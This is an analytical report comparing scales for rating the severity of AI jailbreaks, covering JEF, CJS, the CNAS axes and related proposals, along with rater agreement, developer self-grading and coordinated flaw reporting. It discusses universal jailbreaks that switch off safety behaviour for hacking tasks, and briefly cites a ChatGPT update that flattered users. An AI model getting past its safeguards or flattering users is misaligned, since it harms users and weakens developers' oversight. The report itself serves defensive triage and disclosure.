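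All subjects count equally in S, so reproducing a children's book raises a jailbreak's S as much as explaining how to prepare anthrax does. None of the five standard tests involves hacking, so 0DIN could not have used them to rate Amazon's finding.

Because V and M are shares, they also depend on which models the tester chose. If the tester in 0DIN's example had left out the two vendors and three models that resisted, V and M would both have risen to 1, and the same jailbreak would have scored 8.4 instead of 6.95. 0DIN caps the counts at 5 vendors and 31 models. Always dividing by those caps would prevent the problem, but the example divides by ten models.

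0DIN requires a jailbreak to work on at least one model other than Grok, Mistral and Command R, because it found that these models break their own rules too easily and could inflate the score. Such a list needs regular review, because the template tried on 23 models was much less effective against Grok models in later tests.

### CJS's four axes

The CJS draft covers only hacking. Anthropic began it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so that developers could sort new findings and describe them to governments in the same terms. A rater scores four axes:

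- Capability gain: how far one successful use takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if somebody misuses it.
- Breadth: how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. Many retries lower the score.
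- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

The rater starts with capability gain. If it is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0 (informational). Otherwise the rater adds the four scores and converts the total into a level, up to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack, like those in common tutorials, is CJS-0.

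Raters may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Besides a single very dangerous output, Anthropic gives two reasons for raising it: the developer will not have a fix soon, or the jailbreak is materially worse when combined with another open finding. The ban on lowering the level stops a developer from arguing it down, but it also stops an independent rater from correcting a level that is plainly too high.

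A finding seems most likely to be rated too high when its capability gain is small. Suppose a technique is public, takes no skill and works on every hacking task, so it has the maximum score on the other three axes. It is rated CJS-0 if its capability gain is 0, but a gain of 1 puts its total only three points below the maximum. A one-point disagreement about capability gain can therefore move a finding from the bottom of the scale to near the top.

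The June dispute was about this axis. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could find the same flaws, Fable 5's jailbreak would have been rated CJS-0 regardless of how many tasks it worked on. It would have scored highly on both capability gain and breadth if officials were right that it gave access to the stronger model's full abilities. With a shared scale, the two sides would at least have known which test mattered most, though they would still have had to agree on its result.

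Stopping at zero also conflicts with one of the reasons for raising a level. Two jailbreaks might each give attackers nothing new but give them something dangerous when combined, for example if one gets past the check on prompts and the other gets past the check on replies. Read literally, the draft leaves both at CJS-0. A rater can avoid this by scoring the combination as a separate finding.

### Other proposals

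CNAS proposes that the US government rate jailbreaks on four axes, but it gives no formula for combining them. Universality is the range of requests a jailbreak works on. Depth is whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, and content people could already get elsewhere ranks at the bottom. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, from one sophisticated team to everyone who can read a published prompt. Officials would compare the four results and choose a response to match.

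Without a formula, officials do not have to decide in advance how much depth makes up for a lack of diffusion, but two officials with the same four results could reach different conclusions. CNAS also wants agencies to test each jailbreak on models from across the industry, although the number of models affected is not one of its axes.

The newest industry proposal is from November. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, has proposed a CVSS-style rating that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of the CJS axes, and the companies that started the CJS draft belong to the Forum, so the proposal probably continues that work. Raters should treat it as the current industry position and CJS as the earlier draft.

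Discoverability has no obvious counterpart among the Forum's three criteria, unless ease of deployment covers it. If it doesn't, publishing a technique would raise its CJS rating but leave its Forum rating unchanged, much as it leaves a CVSS base score unchanged. "Scope" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to tasks, as breadth does in CJS, or to models. Raters need to settle which it means before they compare a Forum rating with a CJS level.

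The security non-profit OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for a wider range of problems, including poisoned training data and misaligned agents. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, whose author is a founding member of the project, reports that AIVSS is at version 0.8. The system focuses first on risks from AI agents, produces a numerical score and has adopted elements of SSVC's decision trees.

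The article also points out that CJS does not account for where the model is running. The same jailbreak is a minor nuisance in a customer service chatbot but may be an emergency in an agent that can change a company's live systems. A jailbreak scale could adopt CVSS's environmental metrics, but Resilient Cyber expects most organisations to skip them, as they did with CVSS.

### Which counts each scale includes

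| | JEF | CJS | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks on one model | Share of subjects | Breadth | Universality |
| Settings | No | No | Depth |
| Models | Yes | No | No |
| Developers | Yes | No | No |
| People able to use it | No | Indirectly, through ease of weaponization and discoverability | Diffusion |
| Spread so far | No | Only whether it is public | Diffusion, in part |
| People harmed | No | Only as a possible reason to raise the level | No |
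| Quality of answers | Yes | Part of capability gain | No |
| Gain over existing tools | No | Capability gain | Unlocks |

Broadly, CJS counts tasks but not models, while JEF counts both, giving up to three points for the share of subjects. Neither counts the ordinary users a failure harms.

Each additional model that a jailbreak affects raises its JEF score, whereas other models can lower its CJS rating. If a widely available model gives the same help without a jailbreak, the capability gain in CJS is smaller because attackers already have that help.

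Raters can underrate a technique that works on several equally capable models. Suppose ten models all refuse to help with some attack, and a new technique gets past the safeguards of all ten. A rater who looks at each model separately might reason that attackers can get the same help from the other nine, and enter a capability gain of zero every time. The technique would then be rated CJS-0, although nobody could have got the help without it. To avoid this, raters should measure the gain against what attackers could do without the technique.

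A new jailbreak adds little if a public one already gets the same answers from the same model. The 11 jailbreaks that 0DIN held against Fable 5 don't reduce what a new one adds, because an attacker who has never seen 0DIN's private catalogue gains nothing from it.

CJS accounts only loosely for the number of people harmed. Raters may raise a level for a critical flaw in widely used software, but they do not count its potential victims. JEF and CJS both start from a technique that somebody uses deliberately, so neither can rate a failure with no attacker, such as the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, even though such a failure could affect millions of people.

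### Two findings in opposite order

The two findings in this example are invented, and both are about hacking. Finding A gets two models from one company to locate a type of software flaw that experts could not find with any other tool, but it works for nothing else. Finding B gets nearly every model to explain a wide range of attacks, but only at the level of public textbooks. To apply JEF, the tester replaces 0DIN's standard subjects with three about hacking.

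| | Finding A | Finding B |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors affected | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Models affected | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Subjects | Works on one only, so 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Quality of answers | 95% | 50% |
| **JEF** | **3.65** | **8.35** |
| Gain for attackers | New help, even for experts | None |
| **CJS** | **At least 1** | **0** |

In the JEF score, A gets 0.5 points for vendors, 0.3 for models, 0 for subjects and 2.85 for quality. B gets 2.5 for vendors, 1.35 for models, 3.0 for subjects and 1.5 for quality.

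Under CJS, B scores 0 because it has no capability gain. A scores at or near the maximum for capability gain and low for breadth. Mitchell reports that a total of 0 is informational, so A should reach at least CJS-1. Its exact level depends on how easy the technique is to use and obtain, which JEF does not measure. Raters could then raise the level if A had already revealed a serious flaw in widely used software.

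The order reverses because each scale omits a factor that decides the ranking on the other. JEF has no term for capability gain, so it doesn't lower B's score for repeating textbook material. JEF's quality term doesn't correct for this, since an accurate copy of a public manual would score well. CJS has no term for the number of models or vendors affected, so B gets no credit there for working on almost all of them.

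Small corrections to JEF would not change the order. Even if B's answers were worthless and A's were perfect, B would still lead by 6.85 to 3.8. A would overtake B only if the weight on quality rose from 30% to about 66%, with the other weights shrinking in proportion.

But A's score depends heavily on how the tester averages quality. 0DIN defines quality as an average across the tested models and subjects, while A's 95% covers only the two models that answered. If the eight refusals count as answers of zero quality, A's average falls to 19% and its JEF score to 1.37. B's score only falls from 8.35 to 8.2. Counting refusals also lowers A's score for affecting few models in both the model term and the quality term, so it is better to average only the successful answers and say so.

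Despite its score, B might not earn its finder a bounty. 0DIN normally requires answers of at least 70% quality, and B falls short if its answers reach only 50% on every subject. This threshold screens out some broad but weak jailbreaks before anyone needs to compare their scores.

A defender of JEF would say that B exposes a weakness that five companies share and all need to fix. The answers are harmless only because of the limits of today's models or the tester's choice of questions. If the same technique works on a more capable model next year, attackers could get help that no textbook contains. Old techniques do carry over to new models, as 0DIN's 11 did to Fable 5. Hall calls 11 a minimum because testing ended when Anthropic switched the model off.

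A defender of CJS would reply that developers should first fix the failures that attackers can use now. Criminals can find the information in B with a search engine, while A gives skilled attackers something they have never had. B could become dangerous, which is a reason to retest it on each new model but not to treat it as more urgent than A today.

The CJS side has the better argument on severity, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new can do little harm, no matter how many models it works on. But the JEF side is right that B is the more informative finding about safeguards. A developer that recorded B only as a zero could easily forget it before releasing its next model.

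B's zero for capability gain is also open to dispute. According to Mitchell, a technique can count as severe under CJS if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that an attack takes, even if it reveals nothing new. If B collects scattered public information into a plan that saves an attacker weeks of reading, a rater could reasonably give it a capability gain of 1. If B were also public and easy to use, its high scores on the other axes could then raise its rating above A's.

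### How a rating falls as public tools improve

Capability gain depends on what else is available, so a CJS level can change even when the jailbreak and the model stay the same. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a very widely used logging component. The flaw became public in December 2021.

In every version of a hypothetical example from Anthropic, a jailbroken model finds the Log4Shell flaw. Two versions are set in December 2021, when no other tool or model can find the flaw, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak is severe. Another version is set in the present, when the flaw is famous and every security scanner detects it, so the capability gain and CJS level are both zero.

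The flaw has a CVSS score of 10.0, and a server that still runs the old component is as exposed as it was in 2021. But the jailbreak matters less now, because an attacker no longer needs it to learn about the flaw.

JEF has no such baseline. The jailbreak would get the same score on both dates if it affected the same share of vendors, models and subjects and produced equally good answers. This makes JEF scores easier to compare over time, but an old score can overstate how much a jailbreak still helps an attacker.

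A CJS level should therefore come with a date and a list of the tools the rater used as the baseline. Real cases will be less clear than Log4Shell, because public knowledge arrives in stages. An expert may be able to use a short public description of a flaw days before scanners detect it, while a novice may not. During that time, the capability gain has fallen only for experts.

A rating can also drop in a single day, as it did when Z.ai released the downloadable model GLM-5.3, but only for tasks that model can do. Two models with similar average scores on hacking tests may not be able to find the same flaws.

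CJS forbids lowering a level at the rater's discretion, but when the baseline falls, the rater calculates a new level from new facts. Anyone who disagrees can test the tools on the list.

### Adding scores that only give an order

The scores on an axis such as discoverability are ordinal, meaning they rank findings without measuring the distances between them. A 2 is worse than a 1, but nobody has established that the gap between them equals the gap between a 3 and a 4, or that a point on one axis equals a point on another. Adding the scores treats all these steps as equal.

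The numbers assigned to the score levels can decide which finding ranks higher. Suppose a scale adds up four axes, each scored from 0 to 4. Finding X scores 4 on one axis and 1 on the others, for a total of 7, and finding Y scores 2 on all of them, for a total of 8. Replacing the five possible scores with 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 keeps them in the same order but gives the top two more weight. X then totals 11 and Y still totals 8, so X ranks higher.

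| | Scores | Sum | Sum with the new values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding X | 4, 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 11 |
| Finding Y | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 8 |

Y rates as worse under the original values, but X does under the new ones. Both sets of values represent the same judgments about each axis, so the ranking depends on the choice of numbers.

Addition does have a sound justification in one case. A simple estimate of the harm from a jailbreak is a product:

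expected harm = number of attackers × chance that each succeeds × harm per success.

If one more point on any axis always multiplied the expected harm by the same amount, say ten, adding points would be the same as multiplying the factors, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. A technique with ten times as many users as another and a tenth of the harm per success would then correctly get the same total.

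Anthropic calls its levels logarithmic "in spirit", which fits this reasoning. The same reasoning explains why capability gain needs a special rule. If attackers gain nothing, the product is zero, and zero has no finite logarithm to use as a score. But the reasoning holds only if a point is worth the same on all four axes. Checking that would take data on the harm jailbreaks have caused, and there is hardly any. Nobody has published expert rankings for jailbreaks like those behind CVSS 4.0 either.

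JEF's inputs are shares rather than logarithms, so this justification does not apply to it. A jailbreak that got every model to comply on every subject, but with worthless answers, would score 7.0. Nguyen and colleagues tested a translation attack much like this. It nearly always avoided a refusal but hardly ever produced a useful answer.

Multiplying would correct that error, for example by raising each of JEF's four inputs to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. Worthless answers would then give a score of 0, and finding B would still get 8.0. But finding A, which gives experts new help, would also drop to 0 because an attacker cannot redirect it to other subjects.

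A factor should multiply the rest of the score if little harm is possible without it. Worthless answers are of little use to an attacker, so a zero for quality should bring the total close to zero. A jailbreak that works on only one subject or one model can still be very useful, so a low score for the range of subjects or models should reduce the total without bringing it close to zero. CJS applies this principle to capability gain by stopping when the gain is zero, but a gain of 1 then counts no more toward the total than a point on any other axis.

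### When related axes count the same thing twice

Scores on different axes often rise together. A jailbreak that works on five companies' models will usually affect more models than one that works on a single company's, so JEF's vendor and model terms overlap. A one-line prompt tends to be easy to use and easy to find, which raises both its ease of weaponization and discoverability scores in CJS.

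Overlap of this kind is sometimes justified. Ease of use and ease of discovery both make an attack more likely, so a prompt with both should be rated higher than a prompt with only one. But counting the same fact twice is a mistake, and this could happen in CJS with unreliable jailbreaks. If the model often refuses, the attacker needs many retries, which lowers ease of weaponization. If it complies but many of its answers are wrong, an expert has to sort them, which lowers capability gain. A tester who records only that "30% of attempts succeeded" cannot tell these problems apart and may lower both scores for the same failures.

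The discretionary increase carries the opposite risk. If a single dangerous output has already earned a 4 for capability gain, a rater who raises the level because of that output counts it twice. The increase makes more sense when low scores on the other axes have kept the total down, as they might for finding A.

A rater can check for double counting by writing one sentence of evidence under each axis. If the same sentence appears under two axes, the rater should remove it from one, unless the fact it describes affects the chance or size of an attack in two separate ways.

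### Decision tables as an alternative

A decision table avoids the arithmetic altogether. As in SSVC, the people who design the scale choose a few questions with a few possible answers and agree on a result for every combination. This is an invented example for hacking jailbreaks:

| Capability gain | Private, few tasks | Private, many tasks | Public, few tasks | Public, many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
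| None | Informational | Informational | Informational | Informational |
| Helps novices only | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Helps experts | Medium | High | High | Critical |

If finding A is still private, it rates medium. Finding B is informational in every column. If a rater decides that B does help novices, its rating rises to low or medium, depending on whether the finding is public. Under CJS, the same change could raise it to near the top. The designers decided that a jailbreak that helps only novices never rates higher than medium. Someone who thinks that easy jailbreaks cause most of the harm can see that decision in the middle row and dispute it. In a weighted sum, the equivalent decision is spread across the weights, so it is much harder to find.

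Tables need a cut-off for every question, so a technique that works on just enough tasks to count as "many" can move up a whole level. They also don't rank findings that get the same result, which is awkward for a bounty programme that has to set different rewards for dozens of them. 0DIN's score from 0 to 10 is better suited to setting rewards.

Tables also grow quickly as questions are added. A table with four axes of five levels each would have 625 combinations, too many for a committee to discuss one by one, so designers have to keep the questions few and coarse. The example has no question about models. Adding one, such as whether the technique works on more than one company's models, would double the columns to eight. The designers would then have to decide whether a jailbreak that helps experts is more severe when it works on a second company's model, or whether it only means that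 a second company also has to fix it.

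## Who gives the rating, how far raters agree, and what follows

Raters using the same scale still have to make judgments, such as whether a jailbreak's capability gain is 0 or 1. Two people may rate the same finding differently, and some raters have a reason to prefer a high or low rating.

### How far people agree on software scores

The best evidence on rater agreement comes from CVSS. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work. Each person used version 3.1 to score four software flaws from written descriptions. The study focused on three metrics that experienced raters had said often cause arguments.

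| Flaw | Metric | How raters split |
|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome flaw | Attack Vector | 70% Network, 30% Local |
| Adobe Acrobat flaw | Attack Vector | 60% Local, 40% Network |
| Malicious code in a link | User Interaction | 76% Required, 24% None |
| Malicious code stored on a web page | User Interaction | 58% Required, 42% None |
| Each of five flaws | Scope | about 60% Unchanged, 40% Changed |

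When raters split 60–40, two picked at random agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses. Microsoft and NVD also disagreed on Scope, among other metrics, when they rated EchoLeak. CVSS 4.0 no longer includes Scope.

Participants with more years of CVSS experience did not get measurably more values right. Those who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of the participants had never read them. One participant admitted to picking an attack vector arbitrarily to bring a score down to Low.

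Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them put at least one in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed band, 27 upwards and 24 downwards. This nearly even split looks more like noise than like participants having learned something.

Raters may agree more on ordinary flaws, because Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose cases that cause disputes. Two of the four repeated cases were minor weaknesses that some raters thought CVSS should not score. Most participants considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% found it useful.

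### Language models as raters

Language models could make ratings faster and perhaps more uniform. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Description to Score*, gave six models the descriptions of more than 31,000 published software flaws and asked for the eight CVSS base values. GPT-5 did best, getting 79% of the values right, compared with 57% for always choosing the most common value. On Attack Complexity, GPT-5 beat that simple rule by less than one percentage point.

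If GPT-5's errors on the eight metrics were independent, it would get all eight right for about 15% of flaws. The real share is probably higher, since errors are likely to cluster on badly described flaws.

The models also made many of the same mistakes. All six gave the wrong availability value for 28.7% of the flaws. Training further classifiers to combine the six answers raised average accuracy only from 78.6% to 79.5%. Agreement between several language models is therefore weak evidence that a rating is right, which is also a problem for Mansour Bahar and Wazan's averages across three models.

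The researchers treated the published scores as correct, but people had assigned those scores using the same scale that Wunder and colleagues found inconsistent, so the 79% measures agreement with earlier raters. Newer models may well do better, but no model can reliably supply a fact that the description leaves out. Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers included each flaw's catalogue number, because the models could then recall the published score. A test of automated jailbreak rating would therefore need findings with no published ratings.

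### How to test agreement on jailbreak scales

Anthropic gave no figures on how far raters agree when using its CJS draft. No published study appears to have had several people independently rate the same jailbreaks on CJS, JEF or CNAS's axes.

Such a study could use 40 findings and 24 raters, six each from developers, bounty programmes, government testing bodies and outside research groups. For each finding, every rater would get the same file, with transcripts without the dangerous details, the test results, a list of the tools attackers already have, and a date. Raters would score each axis before seeing the total, which makes it harder to work backwards from a preferred result. Half the findings should have a capability gain close to zero, because CJS levels can change most there. After three months, each rater would score ten findings again in a new order.

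The organisers would have to correct for agreement by chance:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If every rater put 80% of findings at CJS-1 and 20% at CJS-0, two raters assigning levels at random in those proportions would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If real raters agreed 76% of the time, their agreement corrected for chance would be only 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. With five levels, the organisers should count near misses as partial agreement, since CJS-2 and CJS-3 are closer than CJS-0 and CJS-4.

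A second group of raters could receive only the prompt and access to the model, and do their own testing. If only the raters with the shared file agree, the scale works but the testing methods need attention. The study could also check for bias by having developers' staff rate jailbreaks of their own and competitors' models, with the company names removed from half the files.

### Whether developers should grade themselves

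Developers grade most jailbreaks of their own models. In their August 2026 article, Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers often don't publish their criteria, and that a finding one developer rates as most severe might barely interest another. They also argue that developers gain from low ratings. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and a universal jailbreak undermines that claim. A company may also prefer not to acknowledge a report, because a record that it knew of a danger could help people who later sue it for negligence.

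Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025. His email included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated reply. xAI seriously mishandled the report, but this isn't evidence that it rated the jailbreak too low. The article has no case in which an independent expert checked a developer's rating and found it too low. People who report jailbreaks also have an interest in higher ratings, which can bring them larger rewards and more attention.

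The main argument for having developers give the rating is that they have information outsiders lack. Only the developer of a closed model can search its logs for other uses of the technique, see which safeguard failed, and judge whether its monitoring would have caught the account. When one report in Anthropic's 2025 bounty programme looked like a universal jailbreak, the company traced it to a software error, which would have been very hard for an outsider to do. A developer may also have to act within hours, before an outside panel could meet.

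These are good reasons for developers to supply the evidence and make a first rating, but someone else can still check the score. There is a precedent in software security, where EchoLeak's public record lists Microsoft's values next to NVD's. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish their criteria and let reporters appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include such cases in published statistics. The CJS rule against lowering a calculated level doesn't replace an appeal, because a developer that rates its own model still chooses the scores used to calculate it.

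Google excludes jailbreaks from its reward programme for AI flaws. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google says such a programme is meant for security vulnerabilities and abuse, and is the wrong format for problems with what a model writes. Google asks users to report those problems through its products, which can attach details such as the model and the context. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google as saying that repairs require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

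They dispute this because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Peng and colleagues' experiment partly supports them. But the defence it tested was weaker against unseen variants, so Google may be right that the underlying weakness takes longer to fix. Even so, a company can't prioritise reports it hasn't received. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's in-product forms, they could flag a single answer but could not describe the method that produced it.

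### Findings that affect several companies

Confidentiality agreements make it harder to count the models a jailbreak affects. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks may not disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has been fixed. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether participants may warn a second company whose model has the same problem. Anthropic's newer programme, for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking, has no confidentiality agreement and lets participants tell other affected companies, but it offers no payment.

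There is also no common place to send a report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Most had a field for the model's name but no standard field for its version or how the reporter accessed it. Only two had a field for whether the reporter had already made the flaw public, which is the simplest evidence of spread. The researchers found little sign that developers share reports with competitors. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

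Usually nobody is responsible for testing the other models. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the security specialist Lauren McIlvenny points out that someone who finds a flaw in one system is not checking whether other vendors share it. People who report flaws may not have permission to check, since trying to obtain harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies. A report can therefore list only one affected model when the technique works on eight.

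### Proposals for shared reporting and rating

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated repairs between software vendors since 1988. It would accept reports all year, grade them by one set of criteria, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited time to make repairs, after which the finder could publish and collect a bounty funded by the developers. The clearing house would also publish statistics on severity and repair times. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) had already called for standard reports, legal protection for researchers and shared coordination.

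A central collection of unrepaired jailbreaks would attract attackers, a risk that Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. A clearing house would also depend on developers for usage data, and a repair period would do little for an open-weight model.

Longpre and colleagues' FLARE-AI tool addresses the reporting burden. It requires six answers, offers up to 30 fields, and produces one machine-readable report that the user can send to several organisations. It keeps no central copy. One recipient is a CERT/CC platform whose staff can look for the same flaw at other vendors and issue CVE numbers, which would make jailbreaks easier to track. When the researchers released FLARE-AI as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations. The tool can route a report to the right people, but they still have to test and rate the finding.

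Some developers already share jailbreaks privately. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* says that member companies have exchanged collections of them under a voluntary agreement signed in March 2025. The Forum's May brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists the members as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security.

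That list leaves out xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai, whose models did badly in several of the safeguard tests. The Forum plans to try sharing with other developers, but outsiders cannot see how much information its members share now or how quickly they act on it. The Forum also warns in its brief that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. It therefore recommends voluntary channels for near misses and early warnings, and formal reports to government for incidents that meet a precise threshold.

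CNAS proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency run a standing US government process for handling reported jailbreaks. They would reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test them on models from across the industry, rate the result, and decide when it was safe to publish. They would also meet developers every month to assess whether attackers or defenders were ahead. Of the proposals, this one most clearly assigns responsibility for testing other companies' models.

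A government process could still have the fault that Barton-Cooper and Gleave find in developers' grading. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that the White House has announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but is not releasing it publicly. Experts also have doubts about a similar government project, Gold Eagle, a federal programme for coordinating work on software flaws. According to Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, they called the promises made for it overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

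### Matching the response to the kind of breadth

CNAS lists responses that range from patching a jailbreak to cutting off public access, and says that higher risk calls for a stronger one. It does not say which kind of breadth calls for which response. One way to match them is:

| Response | Breadth that justifies it |
|---|---|
| Block the technique on one model | Few tasks, and new wordings fail after the repair |
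| Switch off a feature, such as the use of tools | Many tasks, but only in that setting |
| Rebuild a safeguard | Many tasks, and new wordings still work after a repair |
| Warn other developers | Success on other companies' models that refuse the plain requests |
| Check users' identities | Many people able to use the technique |
| Restore an earlier version | Many ordinary users harmed without an attack |
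| Help likely targets protect themselves | Many potential victims, and a technique that has spread or works on an open-weight model |
| Withdraw the model | Many dangerous tasks, and attackers who have the technique or could easily get it |

Breadth can also determine how the finder of a jailbreak discloses it. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classes universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, and reports such vulnerabilities to developers before telling the public. It treats most other weaknesses in safeguards as behavioural flaws.

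Identity checks are most useful against people who would misuse a model only if they could do so easily and anonymously. They are less likely to stop a well-funded group that can obtain accounts under other names. A developer can restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, without evidence of attackers.

Breadth alone never justifies withdrawing a model. The jailbreak must also give attackers substantial help that they could not get elsewhere, and the developer must have no quicker way to stop it. The number of models affected can even count against withdrawing one of them. If a jailbreak works equally well on ten models of similar ability and one is withdrawn, attackers can move to the other nine, so officials would have to act on all ten to achieve much.

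Officials also have to allow for disagreement between raters. Suppose each rater recommends withdrawal for 80% of the findings that justify it and 10% of those that don't. If two independent raters must agree, those rates fall to 64% and 1%. A government could let one rater trigger a short, reversible restriction and require two for anything longer. The second rating adds much less if both raters rely on the same test results or the same language model.

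### Signs of a bad rating

Suppose a company announces "a universal jailbreak with a 90% success rate, severity 8.5 out of 10", and gives no other details.

The tester may have tried only one model. Under JEF, a jailbreak that works on the only model tested counts as affecting 100% of models and vendors, which is worth four of the ten points. Under CJS, testing one model can make the capability gain look too large, because the rater doesn't know whether other models give the same help when asked plainly.

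The announcement also doesn't give the number of attempts, so the tester could have reached 90% with a technique that rarely works by trying it many times on each request. Without a date, readers can't tell which version of the safeguards the tester faced or which tools attackers had at the time.

Reporting a total score without its component scores is the hardest fault to work around. An 8.5 could mean that a jailbreak gets excellent answers from a few models or mediocre answers from nearly all of them, and a developer would respond differently to each. Readers also can't find out why a second rater gave the same jailbreak a 6.
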